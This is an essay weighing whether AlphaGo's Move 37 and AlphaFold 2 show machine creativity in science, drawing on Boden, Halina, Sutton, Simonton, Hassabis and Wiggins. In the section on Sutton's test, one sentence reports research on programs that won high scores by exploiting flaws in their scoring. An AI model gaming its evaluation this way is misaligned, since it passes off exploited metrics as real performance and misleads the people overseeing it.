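# Move 37, AlphaFold and the rarity of human breakthroughs as measures of machine creativity in science

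## The two events and what "creative" means

The computer program AlphaGo played Move 37 in Seoul on 10 March 2016, in the second game of its Go match against the South Korean professional Lee Sedol. Expert commentators first took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and in 2020 its predictions came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built both programs. People who argue about whether machines can be creative in science now use the two cases as measures, some to show that machines already make discoveries and others to show what is still missing. Breakthroughs, meaning results that experts judge both new and of lasting importance, are rare in human science too, which affects what one can reasonably ask of a machine.

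### Go and the match in Seoul

Go is a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. They try to capture each other's stones or surround empty space, which counts as territory (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). The size of the board makes the game difficult. Black has 361 points to choose from on the first move and White has 360 on the second, so the first four moves alone can be played in more than sixteen billion ways, and the games in Seoul lasted between 176 and 280 moves. Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, puts the number of possible board positions at 10 to the power of 170, compared with about 10 to the power of 80 atoms in the observable universe. No computer can work through every continuation, and in 2015 the best earlier Go programs still played at amateur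 level. AlphaGo examined only a small share of the possible moves, using neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) to pick out the promising ones and judge the positions they led to.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5 to 0. It then played Lee Sedol, a far stronger opponent with 18 world titles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, recorded that match game by game in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). AlphaGo secured the match by winning the first three games, then lost the fourth and won the fifth, for a final score of 4 to 1. More than 200 million people watched.

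AlphaGo, playing Black, made Move 37 about an hour into the second game. It placed the stone in a largely open area on the right side of the board, on the fifth line from the edge. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a computer analysis of the game, labels the move a shoulder hit, the Go term for a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Professionals often played shoulder hits on the fourth line, but on the fifth the move seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the side.

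One of the two English-language commentators called Move 37 very surprising, and the other said, "I thought it was a mistake," according to a report from Seoul on cur.at. Fan Hui, who was in the building, said he had never seen a human play such a move and kept repeating that it was beautiful. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply. He later said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities until this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

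In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Sarah Dean (2026), who teaches a machine learning course at Cornell, sets Lee's remark beside one by a DeepMind engineer in the documentary about the match. The engineer called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean basically agrees. The two remarks are compatible because Lee was talking about a move and the engineer about the program that produced it. Much of the later disagreement is about whether "creative" should describe the move or the program.

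In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 turned a losing position around, and Go professionals named it "God's Touch". A member of the AlphaGo team told the University of Toronto soon afterwards that AlphaGo had put the chance of that move at one in ten thousand. DeepMind gives the same figure for move 37, but only move 37 became a byword.

### Proteins and the contest that AlphaFold 2 won

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. A gene specifies their order. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. An antibody binds to a virus because their surfaces fit, and many drugs work by lodging in a pocket of a target protein. Biologists can read a chain's sequence quickly and cheaply, but measuring its shape requires X-rays or electron microscopes and often months or years of work. Researchers had worked for about fifty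 years on structure prediction, which means working out the shape from the sequence alone.

The field measures its progress through CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or will soon measure, but have not yet published. They give the competing teams only the sequences, and independent assessors compare the teams' predicted shapes with the measured ones. Teams cannot adjust their methods to fit the answers, because these are not yet public, so a good score is good evidence that a method can predict unknown shapes. AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round by a wide margin.

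Move 37 is a single move in a single game of Go, while AlphaFold 2 is a method that DeepMind has since applied to about 200 million proteins. Both had an outside check that nobody could dispute. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and a predicted protein structure either closely matches the measured one or does not.

### New, valuable and surprising

*What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, includes the question of whether AlphaGo's extensive search makes the move less creative. One participant answered that nobody could say until someone defined "creative."

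*Creativity in AI*, a survey by Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024), cites a count from 2000 that had already found more than one hundred definitions of creativity. Most philosophers and psychologists nonetheless use what they call the standard definition, which dates from the 1950s and requires a creative product to be both new and valuable. Novelty alone is not enough, because a random process can produce endless original nonsense. People can be creative in designing instruments of torture, so some theorists take value to mean effectiveness towards an intended end, whether or not that end is good. On that reading, the value of a Go move is its contribution to winning, and the value of a predicted protein structure is its accuracy together with whatever biologists can do with it.

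Recognition of a discovery's value can also come late. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. Anyone who assesses a human or machine discovery within a year or two risks undervaluing or overvaluing it.

Boden adds surprise as a third condition. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, a shorter introduction, Boden distinguishes three kinds of surprise. A result can surprise because it was improbable, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. It can surprise because it fits a familiar way of thinking but nobody had noticed. Or it can be an idea that seems impossible for anyone to have had. Ismayilzada and colleagues compare the three-part definition with the United States Patent Office's requirements that an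 invention be new, useful and non-obvious.

"New" is also ambiguous. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea four centuries earlier, but it is new to the girl, and Boden counts it as truly imaginative. Boden calls this psychological creativity. Historical creativity is the special case in which, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had the idea before. For a psychologist studying how minds produce ideas, the girl and Shakespeare are equally good subjects, but a breakthrough has to be historically new. A machine that rediscovers a known law of physics without having encountered it may be psychologically creative, but it has added nothing to physics.

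Some philosophers think these conditions are not sufficient. Ismayilzada and colleagues report Berys Gaut's example of the earth's crust, whose movements produce diamonds that are valuable and sometimes original, though hardly anyone would call the crust creative. Gaut concludes that creativity requires agency, a capacity for beliefs, desires or intentions. He adds that agency is not enough, since a person who accidentally knocks paint onto a canvas has not made a creative picture, however good it looks. Someone who accepts the agency condition can fully admire move 37 and still deny that AlphaGo was creative.

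### Combining, exploring, transforming

Boden's other contribution is a division of creativity into kinds, according to how the new idea comes about.

Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Boden's everyday example is a political cartoon. Ken Livingstone, the first elected mayor of London, was well known for liking newts, and cartoonists drew him with a newt's crest and tail. The drawing works because readers can find the link between the two ideas, whereas ideas chosen at random would usually have none.

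Exploratory creativity means finding new things within an existing set of rules, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Styles of painting, branches of chemistry and national cuisines are all examples. Boden compares the explorer to a driver who leaves the motorway for a small road and finds a pretty village that was already on the map but that they had never visited.

Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think of things they could not have thought of before. In the driving example, this means re-routing the motorway. Her scientific example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. As long as chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, nobody could propose that benzene was a ring. Kekulé dropped that assumption, which opened up a whole field of chemistry.

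Boden does not treat exploration as second-rate, although transformation attracts the most admiration. She writes that the vast majority of what historically creative artists and scientists do is exploratory, and that even Mozart, or Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring spaces that their few moments of transformation had opened. She also concedes that the border between exploration and transformation is blurred. Any rule change, however trivial, makes something possible that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

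In Go, no legal move alters the rules, so every move is exploratory if those rules define the space. But professionals also have their own rules about which moves are worth considering, and a fifth-line shoulder hit in that position went against them. The AlphaGo researcher who spoke to the University of Toronto thought that move 37 could challenge long-held beliefs about the game. Whether the move explored a space or changed one depends on which set of rules is taken to define the space.

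Hassabis has his own scale of creativity, which Ismayilzada and colleagues trace to 2018. The lowest level is interpolation, a new blend of existing examples. Extrapolation goes beyond anything seen so far but stays within the same class, such as a chess move unlike any earlier one. Invention creates a new class, such as chess itself. He still holds to this ranking in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), where he praises move 37 as a glimpse of machines thinking outside the box and adds that true invention would mean devising a game as deep and elegant as Go.

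### "A Move 37 moment"

By 2025 people were using "move 37" as a general term. Early that year Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a "move 37" as something that an AI discovers by trial and error and that even human experts find new, surprising and secretly brilliant. This description is very close to Boden's three conditions. The phrase had also reached business audiences. The podcast The Artificial Intelligence Show lists a 2025 conference talk titled "The Move 37 Moment for Knowledge Workers".

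People used the phrase more often in 2026, and they did not all mean the same thing by it. In March, Hassabis applied it to AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that searches for better algorithms, because it had discovered a new method of matrix multiplication. The same month, the Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki announced "my personal move 37 or more" after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved a problem he had written for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard test questions. Eight months earlier, according to Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, he had called AI a very advanced calculator. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model succeeded in one of ten additional runs, on a problem that no model had solved before. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers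 that had stood since 1859. Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggested that this might be the Move 37 moment of mathematics.

Naskręcki uses the phrase to describe a change of mind. He had set the problem and knew its answer, so the model could impress him without finding anything historically new. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was new to everyone. Yates uses the phrase for a turning point in a whole profession, when its members realise that machines have overtaken them. Someone who announces a Move 37 moment may therefore be reporting a discovery, or only the experts' astonishment.

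AlphaFold 2 is the stock example of a machine producing something of value to science, whereas Move 37 is the one usually cited for surprising experts. Hassabis reports that more than three million researchers use the database of predicted structures, for work ranging from malaria vaccines to enzymes that break down plastic. He and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Ismayilzada and colleagues cite the program as their example of AI that discovers new scientific knowledge.

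There are three competing views of the two cases. The first is that AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 both made creative discoveries, because what they produced was new and valuable, regardless of how they produced it. The second is that they were creative, but only within the rules, the goal and the way of describing the problem that people had fixed before the search began. The third is that the creativity belongs to the people who chose the problems, built the programs and recognised what the results were worth.

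## The view that both systems made creative discoveries

The simplest argument for this view rests only on results. Suppose a young Korean professional had played Move 37, and a biochemist had found a way to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Go players would have called the move creative, biologists would have called the method a great discovery, and nobody would have first asked how either person thought of it. The standard definition of creativity and Boden's added condition of surprise don't depend on who or what did the work, so anyone who refuses to call a machine creative needs a further reason.

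Marta Halina, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, finds in *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021) that AlphaGo meets all three of Boden's conditions, and bases this on more than one move. Go players study joseki, sequences of moves that both sides regard as balanced. AlphaGo regularly abandoned them a move or more early to play elsewhere, to its advantage. It also introduced a joseki that crawls along the second line, although players have a proverb that the second line is the route to defeat. Before the match, professionals had thought human play was converging on perfection. The Korean Go Association gave AlphaGo its highest rank, partly for creative play.

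The argument fits AlphaFold 2 less well. A biologist who works out one more protein structure earns credit for skill and patience, but perhaps not for creativity. Solving the fifty-year-old problem of predicting protein structures would count as creative, but the solution is the method itself, which people at DeepMind devised.

People can also misjudge how a result came about. In an Oxford experiment, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, and researchers thought she might understand what hooks do. As Halina recounts, biologists later found that New Caledonian crows, her species, make hooked tools in the wild, so Betty may have been following a natural routine. When a person plays a brilliant move, onlookers assume the player had some understanding of why it was good, and they withdraw their praise if it turns out to have been a slip of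 the hand. They cannot assume this understanding in a machine.

In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman argue that AI systems can make discoveries without capacities such as reflective awareness or domain-general understanding. They reject the view that a discoverer must have such capacities, which they call cognitivism. Most defenders of AlphaGo and AlphaFold go further and argue that the process was creative too.

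### Silver on self-play

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, has made the claim most directly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints a 2020 interview in which he called move 37 "a clear instance where we could say computers exhibited creativity". His reasons closely follow the standard definition of creativity. The move broke a rule that Go players learn from childhood, AlphaGo won with it, and players have since accepted the idea as reasonable.

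A year earlier, in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), Silver had made an argument based on how AlphaZero learns. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, starts with only the rules of a game and learns by playing against itself. It tries something, keeps it if it helps to win, and builds on it. Silver describes this as "a million mini-discoveries", and he calls learning from scratch "almost the essence of creativity" because no human supplied the insights.

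His best evidence comes from AlphaGo Zero, which also learned Go without human games. During forty days of training, it rediscovered the joseki that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some in favour of its own, which top players now study. In Boden's terms, the rediscovered joseki were only psychologically creative, while its own were historically new. The same process produced both, which makes it hard to attribute the new ones to luck or copying.

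DeepMind first trained the program that played move 37 on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong human players, and only then let it play itself. Silver's argument about learning from nothing therefore applies better to AlphaGo's successors than to AlphaGo. He also acknowledges that all these programs need enormous computing power for one specialised task, whereas a person does not need another two thousand years to work out how to play when the rules change.

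AlphaGo was not the only program to surprise experts in this way. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. Libratus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held only $100 or $200. Good players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players, but many have since adopted them. The cases were chosen for being surprising, so they can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs, but they do make it unlikely that move 37 was a fluke.

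### Whether the search amounts to insight

Halina tests AlphaGo's process against the standards that psychologists apply to animals. Psychologists call it insight when an animal suddenly produces a complete solution without trial and error. In one test, the experimenter hangs food from a perch on a long string. A raven has to pull up a length of string, hold it under a foot, and repeat until it reaches the food. Some ravens do this on the first trial. Psychologists usually explain this by saying that the bird can run through the actions in its head before trying them, and that it understands general properties of objects, such as weight and rigidity, that carry over from one problem to another.

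Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the first capacity. Before each move, it carries out a tree search, simulating possible moves and replies. A neural network called the policy network guides the search by giving each legal move a probability. AlphaGo follows a line of play, adds a new move to it, and estimates how good the resulting position is. The estimate combines the value network's prediction of who will win from that position with the result of a fast simulated game played on from there. AlphaGo uses the estimate to update its evaluation of each move in the line, then repeats the process. When the search ends, it plays the move it tried most often.

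AlphaGo can consider a move without making it, much as the raven can. Its search also gives a bonus to moves it has rarely visited, so it sometimes examines moves that the policy network rates as unpromising. Without that bonus, AlphaGo would stay much closer to what it learned in training.

AlphaGo lacks the second capacity. It models only a 19-by-19 board under one set of Chinese rules. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who holds all four corners. A human player can adapt to that rule after a one-sentence explanation, but AlphaGo cannot play this version successfully. Halina concludes that AlphaGo does not have the kind of insight that psychologists look for in animals.

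Halina nonetheless credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity, Boden's term for changing the rules. In a talk abstract, Halina (2020, *Creativity and AI*) says it did this through "something akin to instrumental conditioning", in which an animal repeats whatever has brought it a reward. Her explanation turns on functional fixedness, the habit of seeing a thing only in its usual role. People given a candle, matches and a box of tacks and told to fix the candle to a wall rarely think of tacking up the box as a shelf. Proverbs and joseki (standard corner sequences) help people learn Go, but they may fix players' thinking in the same way. AlphaGo played tens of millions of games against itself and reached judgements that departed from these proverbs and sequences.

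Halina takes the rules in question to be the way professionals think about Go. Boden's wording allows this, because it ties a conceptual space to a social group. But on this reading, the transformation happened to the players. Move 37 did not change AlphaGo's own rules, goal or way of representing the board.

### Sutton's three steps

Halina's argument concerns one program, while Richard Sutton has offered a general test. Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and helped found reinforcement learning, the method of learning by trial and reward that AlphaGo used. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* describes his 2026 talk "AI Creativity and Discovery".

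Sutton begins with generative AI, programs that learn from a huge number of examples and produce similar text or pictures. He says that when their output is good, the credit usually belongs to the examples. When it is truly new, it has gone beyond the examples, which people call hallucination if the question was a factual one. He borrows an old joke about a paper that is both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. A program that imitates examples can produce something new, but it has no way to test whether the result is useful.

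Sutton argues that to make a discovery, a system has to produce variations, evaluate them, and retain the ones that work. He finds this pattern in evolution, scientific method, planning and reinforcement learning. In his view, generative models can produce variations, but without evaluation a system has no basis for choosing which ones to retain, so a good new idea "flickers into existence" and is lost. The evaluation may come from a person who picks the best of several pictures, or from a clear goal, such as checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs.

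He then lists systems that pass. In AlphaGo, the search produces candidate moves, the value network and simulated games evaluate them, and the program keeps the best. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so a computer can check every step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can run the code it writes and check whether it passes the tests. He also includes AlphaFold. Sutton says all of these systems have extra features "that make them capable of true creativity and true discovery". He criticizes models that do not evaluate their output when they run, but grants that imitation is useful for tasks such as summaries, where novelty is not wanted.

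The test considers whether a system selected its output, which the argument from results leaves out. AlphaGo picked move 37 over the alternatives. A random number generator will eventually print a brilliant Go move too, but nobody would call it creative, because it is just as likely to print any other move.

This also means that a discovery can be no better than the evaluation used to find it. Dharna and colleagues describe many programs that earned a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and they attribute these exploits to the same process that produced move 37. Winning at Go is an unusually safe goal because an unexpected way to win still counts as a win.

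### Blind variation and selective retention

Sutton's three steps go back at least to 1960, when the psychologist Donald Campbell set out the theory of blind variation and selective retention. In a passage quoted in Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995), Campbell called this process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". He reasoned that to gain new knowledge, people have to go beyond what they already know. They cannot tell from existing knowledge which attempts will succeed, so they have to try things and keep what works.

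"Blind" does not mean random. Dean Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, says that he himself blurred the two for years and that Campbell never did. An attempt is blind to the extent that the person making it does not yet know whether it will work. Simonton turns this into a formula for how creative an idea is to the person who has it:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

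Here p is the probability that the idea comes to mind at once, u is how useful it proves, and v is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. Each runs from 0 to 1. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores about 0.41. Since the three terms are multiplied, an idea that is obvious, useless or already known to work scores zero. For example, solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula scores zero for creativity, even though the answer is correct.

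Simonton devised the formula for human minds, but it also applies well to move 37. If p is DeepMind's figure of one in ten thousand and u is 1, then c is almost exactly 1 − v, so the score depends on how much information AlphaGo had about the move's value before it searched. If it had only a little, say v = 0.2, the move scores 0.8.

Campbell's critics reply that experts' guesses are not blind, because experts guide them with what they know. AlphaGo's guesses were guided too. Its policy network could predict an expert's next move 56 per cent of the time, and without search it beat a strong amateur program in 85 per cent of their games. Simonton accepts that guidance and blindness come in degrees and that one idea can have some of each. This makes the theory less bold but keeps it from being obviously false. It now claims only that wherever knowledge runs out, someone or something has to try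 possibilities and check them. That is true of AlphaGo, and its method of checking is easy to identify.

### Goldberg's objection

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language processing, disputes Sutton's distinction between AlphaFold, which Sutton lists as a discoverer, and ordinary language models, which he lists as imitators. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 largely on protein sequences paired with shapes that laboratories had already measured. The network guessed a shape, and the backpropagation algorithm adjusted its internal numbers to bring the next guess closer to the recorded answer. Developers use the same algorithm to teach a language model to guess the next word of a recorded text. AlphaFold had no opponent and no self-play. When a biologist gives it a new sequence, it predicts a structure without comparing that prediction to the real protein.

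Writers in Campbell's own tradition would not have counted AlphaFold's predictions as creative discoveries. Cziko distinguishes selection from instruction, in which the environment shapes a thing directly. A locksmith can push a blank key into a lock, look at the marks the lock leaves, and file the key to fit, without trying a hundred different keys. Cziko classes backpropagation as instruction. AlphaFold passes its draft structure back through the network several times, but Simonton does not count procedures of that sort as trial and error, because each round corrects the last one and is not an independent attempt. AlphaFold also scores badly on his formula, where it resembles the quadratic formula more than move 37. Its answer is the first one it produces, so p is close to 1 and c is close to 0, however accurate the structure.

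The objection also damages the other half of Sutton's argument. AlphaFold's structures are new, since nobody had measured most of those proteins, and many are accurate. If AlphaFold is an imitator, then an imitator can regularly produce things that are both novel and good, and the joke about the paper is wrong as a general claim about learning from examples. Otherwise, Sutton needs to explain what makes AlphaFold different, since the three steps don't cover this.

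The best reply draws on a distinction Sutton made a year before the talk, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), between predicting the world and predicting what people say. Someone who predicts an event can see whether it happens, so the prediction has what he calls a ground truth. A language model, he argued, learns only what a person would say next, and nothing makes one continuation the right one. AlphaFold's training examples are measurements of nature, so it has a ground truth that a program trained to talk like biologists lacks. A protein has its shape whatever biologists believe about it, so a program that learns the pattern well enough can be right where every biologist is wrong.

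This difference is real, but it lies more in the questions than in the programs. Plenty of text has a ground truth too, including tables of measurements and worked sums, and a language model's answer to a chemistry question can be right or wrong just as a predicted structure can. Sutton himself told Patel that mathematics is different, because there a model can have the goal of finding a proof. The reply would also count too many things as creative. A chemist can draw a line through the boiling points of ten related compounds and read off the eleventh. Nobody would call the line creative, even though the answer is new, has a ground truth and may well be correct.

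A second reply is that AlphaFold does evaluate its output. It gives each part of a structure a confidence score, and researchers can use the scores to choose among several predictions, which is a form of selection at run time. But AlphaFold learned to score itself from the same known examples. A language model can also produce several answers, grade them and keep the best, so if a learned score is enough, ordinary language models could meet the standard with a few extra lines of code.

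*The Principle of Blind Variation*, an essay that follows Campbell, accepts that people often solve problems without guessing blindly, but explains that they do so using knowledge gained through earlier trial and error. By this reasoning, AlphaFold could count as creative because it draws on the work of the laboratories that measured protein structures and the engineers who tried out designs and kept those that scored well. Language models would count too, because they draw on the work of people who corrected their drafts. Most of the credit would then go to the people who did the trial and error.

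Each of these replies changes the criterion instead of defending it. Sutton's original version requires something to test the variations and select among them, which AlphaGo does without help. AlphaFold meets it only if the biologists who check its predictions count as part of the system, but then a language model whose answers somebody checks meets it too. AlphaProof contains a language model and meets the criterion because a proof checker is attached, so what matters is whether the system includes a way to test its output. Whether such combinations have found anything of comparable importance is a separate question about their results. AlphaFold's claim to creativity must also rest on its results, and the argument for it was weakest there, because the most creative thing about AlphaFold may be its design.

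## The view that they were creative only within rules set by people

Demis Hassabis, who has as much reason as anyone to praise AlphaGo and AlphaFold, doesn't think either has shown the highest kind of creativity. He accepts that move 37 was new and good, but AlphaGo found it within a game that people had invented, and he thinks inventing the game was the greater achievement.

### Hassabis's three levels

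On a panel at MIT in 2023, Hassabis ranked three kinds of creativity: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. His talk prompted the discussions behind *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026). An image generator interpolates when it learns from a million photographs of cats and draws a cat that resembles many of them without copying any. Move 37 was extrapolation because it was unlike what professionals played but was still a move in Go, which is itself an example of invention.

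AlphaGo's design helps explain the step from interpolation to extrapolation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis says that a trained model captures what people already know, and that finding something new requires a search on top of the model. He credits AlphaGo's tree search with finding move 37. Since the space is too large to search at random, the search also needs an objective function, a number to maximize or minimize, which in Go is the chance of winning.

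Hassabis's standard for true invention is creating a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. A program could easily produce thousands of new rule sets by varying the board, the pieces and the way to win, but most of the games would be dull. Somebody would have to learn to play each game well to find out whether it was deep, and nobody has a numerical measure of whether a game is elegant or worthy of study. The hard part is therefore evaluating the results, which AlphaGo could do by using Go's rules to determine who had won.

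Hassabis once designed video games. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, that before writing any code he would picture a child playing the game and imagine where the child would struggle and what would be fun. This let him evaluate a game that did not yet exist, but it depended on knowing a good deal about children.

His scientific examples of the highest level are general relativity, the basis of his Einstein test, and a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis, which he thinks is harder to come up with than to prove. In *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »*, Imperatrice (2026) reports a similar view from Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who says current models cannot make the intellectual "leap" to a new idea.

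### How the levels compare with Boden's kinds

Extrapolation looks roughly like Boden's exploratory creativity, and invention like her transformational creativity. But interpolation also stays within existing rules, so Boden would usually count it as exploration too. Her combinational creativity has no level of its own in Hassabis's ranking. For example, the cartoon of Ken Livingstone as a newt blends two familiar things but doesn't average them, as interpolation would.

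Hassabis's invention and Boden's transformation differ more. Transformation changes an existing set of rules, but whoever invented Go did not have to change another game. A small rule change, such as the corner bonus in Tibetan Go, is a transformation of a sort, but Hassabis would hardly call it an invention.

Conjectures fit Boden's scheme least well. In the eighteenth century, Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. An ancient Greek mathematician could have understood this. It changed no rules and introduced no concepts, so Boden would probably call it exploratory. Hassabis would put a conjecture that good at his highest level. That level therefore covers two abilities, choosing a good question and forming a new concept, and a machine might acquire one without the other.

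### The argument from given rules

The argument that AlphaGo and AlphaFold were creative only in a limited way has four steps:

1. A search needs a set of candidates and a way to tell better ones from worse ones.
2. People supplied both. They gave AlphaGo the board, the legal moves and the winning condition, and they gave AlphaFold the protein problem, the known structures and the scoring.
3. The two systems looked for good answers inside this frame, meaning the rules, the goal and the way of describing the problem that people had fixed beforehand.
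4. The most important human discoveries changed the frame. Kekulé added rings to the shapes that chemists considered, and Einstein gave up the assumption that time passes at the same rate for everyone.

Hassabis's account of how DeepMind chooses problems supports the second step. In an interview with James Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he lists three things he looks for: an enormous space of combinations to search, enough data to learn a model of that space (or a simulator that can generate more), and a clear objective. DeepMind chose Go and protein folding partly because they met these criteria, so the two successes are weak evidence of what such systems would do on problems that don't.

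The argument fits AlphaGo well, with one exception. Hassabis said in a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026) that games suited DeepMind's early research because people had designed them to be challenging and they had clear objectives. People defined what counted as winning, but they did not tell AlphaGo how to judge a position halfway through a game. The engineers of traditional chess programs wrote such judgements by hand, an approach that never worked for Go, where every stone is worth the same and strong players rely on patterns and intuition. AlphaGo learned its judgements instead, and so worked out much of how to play well.

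AlphaFold 2 had less freedom. Hassabis describes its objective as minimising free energy, a physical quantity that is low when a protein has settled into its natural shape. But it was trained on about 150,000 measured shapes that structural biologists had spent decades collecting, so people had supplied the right answers as well as the problem. The problem also had a fixed form, with one sequence as input and one shape as output. Hassabis calls the result a static snapshot, since proteins change shape as they interact. People at DeepMind decided that AlphaFold 3 should predict those interactions, which nothing in AlphaFold 2's training could have led it to attempt.

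### Wiggins's search one level up

The fourth step assumes that changing a frame is different in kind from searching inside one. Geraint Wiggins, a computer scientist then at Goldsmiths in London, gives a reason to doubt this in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006), where he tries to make Boden's distinction exact.

He starts with a universe, U, that contains every possible idea. A set of rules, R, picks out the ideas that belong to a particular conceptual space, C:

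C = {c ∈ U : R accepts c}

Another set of rules, T, describes how a particular creator gets from one idea to the next, and a third, E, is used to judge how good an idea is. Boden did not separate R from T. Wiggins illustrates the difference with an expert organist who can harmonise a hymn tune in the style of Bach at first sight, and a student who struggles to do it at all. They work under the same R, but the organist has a much better T. A creator's T may lead to only part of C, so some ideas that R allows can be out of that creator's reach.

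Move 37 was in that position. It was legal, so it had always been in C, but the professionals' habits of thought did not lead them to it. When they accepted the idea, their T changed and R stayed the same. Wiggins does not think a change in T amounts to a paradigm shift, Thomas Kuhn's term for a change in the concepts and standards of a field. On this reading, Halina's claim that AlphaGo showed transformational creativity is true only in a weak sense. Go does not fit Wiggins's account neatly, though, because he treats T as one person's technique, and a whole profession shared the proverbs that AlphaGo did not follow.

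Wiggins then points out that R and T must themselves be written in some language. Someone who wants to change them can search among all the rule sets that the language can express. This search has the same parts as the original one:

| Part of the search | In Go | One level up |
|---|---|---|
| The universe, U | Every possible idea | Every rule set that the language can express |
| What counts as a candidate, R | The rules of legal play | Rules for what makes a rule set well formed |
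| How the creator searches, T | A player's habits, or AlphaGo's networks and tree search | A method for altering rule sets |
| What counts as good, E | Winning | Whether the altered rules lead to something new that the original E values |

So transformational creativity is exploratory creativity applied to the rules themselves. Kekulé's discovery fits this description. Chemists already judged a theory by whether it explained their data, whatever shape it gave the molecule. Kekulé changed the rules for what counted as a possible molecule, and the new rules explained the data better.

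If Wiggins is right, search never gives way to some other process. AlphaGo's training already involved a little search at a higher level, because self-play changed its T (its search strategy) by strengthening whatever led to wins. AlphaEvolve also works partly at that level, since it searches for methods of getting answers. People still supplied the test of success in both cases.

Searching for new rules can be much harder than searching within given ones, even when the two searches have the same form, because evaluating one new rule set may require a whole search under those rules. Hassabis reports that AlphaZero mastered chess in hours. A program that tested a thousand new games this way would need a thousand such training runs, and would learn only how to play the games, not whether any was worth studying. Earlier research also gives some reason for caution. In the 1990s and early 2000s,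 researchers tried to evolve programs by varying them and keeping the best, but Hassabis told the Lex Fridman Podcast that these systems never developed properties beyond those their designers had put in. He thinks language models may help overcome this limit, and he notes that natural evolution did produce new properties.

Wiggins's scheme also works best when the old standard of success survives the change, as it did for Kekulé. It explains much less about how a discovery can change the standard itself, which he leaves to future work. This gap is serious for the "invent Go" criterion, because the inventor of a new kind of game cannot simply judge it by the old game's winning condition.

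Finally, Wiggins says that a creator has to be in some sense aware of the rules to transform them, and he calls an accidental change serendipity. AlphaGo had no means of considering different rules. The gap between AlphaGo and Kekulé may be one of degree, but AlphaGo did not change R at all.

### Great work inside given rules

A more practical objection is that much admired human science would also fail Hassabis's highest test. Max Perutz and John Kendrew shared the 1962 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for working out the structures of haemoglobin and myoglobin, the first protein structures to be determined. They needed new methods, but they were answering a question that other scientists already understood. Hassabis and Jumper also won their prize for answering an old question. Most prizewinning science is probably like this, although the proportion depends on how large a change in the rules must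 be to count.

Wiggins argues that an exploratory discovery can be more significant than many transformational ones. Some ideas inside a space are so hard to reach that hardly anyone's search method (T) will find them, while a change of rules may add only one new idea, and not a very good one. It is therefore unreasonable to dismiss move 37 or AlphaFold merely because people had fixed the rules.

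Hassabis can accept all this, because he means his levels to identify an ability that machines lack, not to determine which results deserve prizes. "Asking the right question is the hardest part of science," he says in Hassabis and Manyika. He thinks taste in choosing questions separates great scientists from good ones, since nearly all professionals have the technical skill. Perutz worked on haemoglobin for more than twenty years before he had its structure. He had to judge that this protein was worth the time and that X-rays could eventually reveal its shape, even though he did not invent the question of protein structure.

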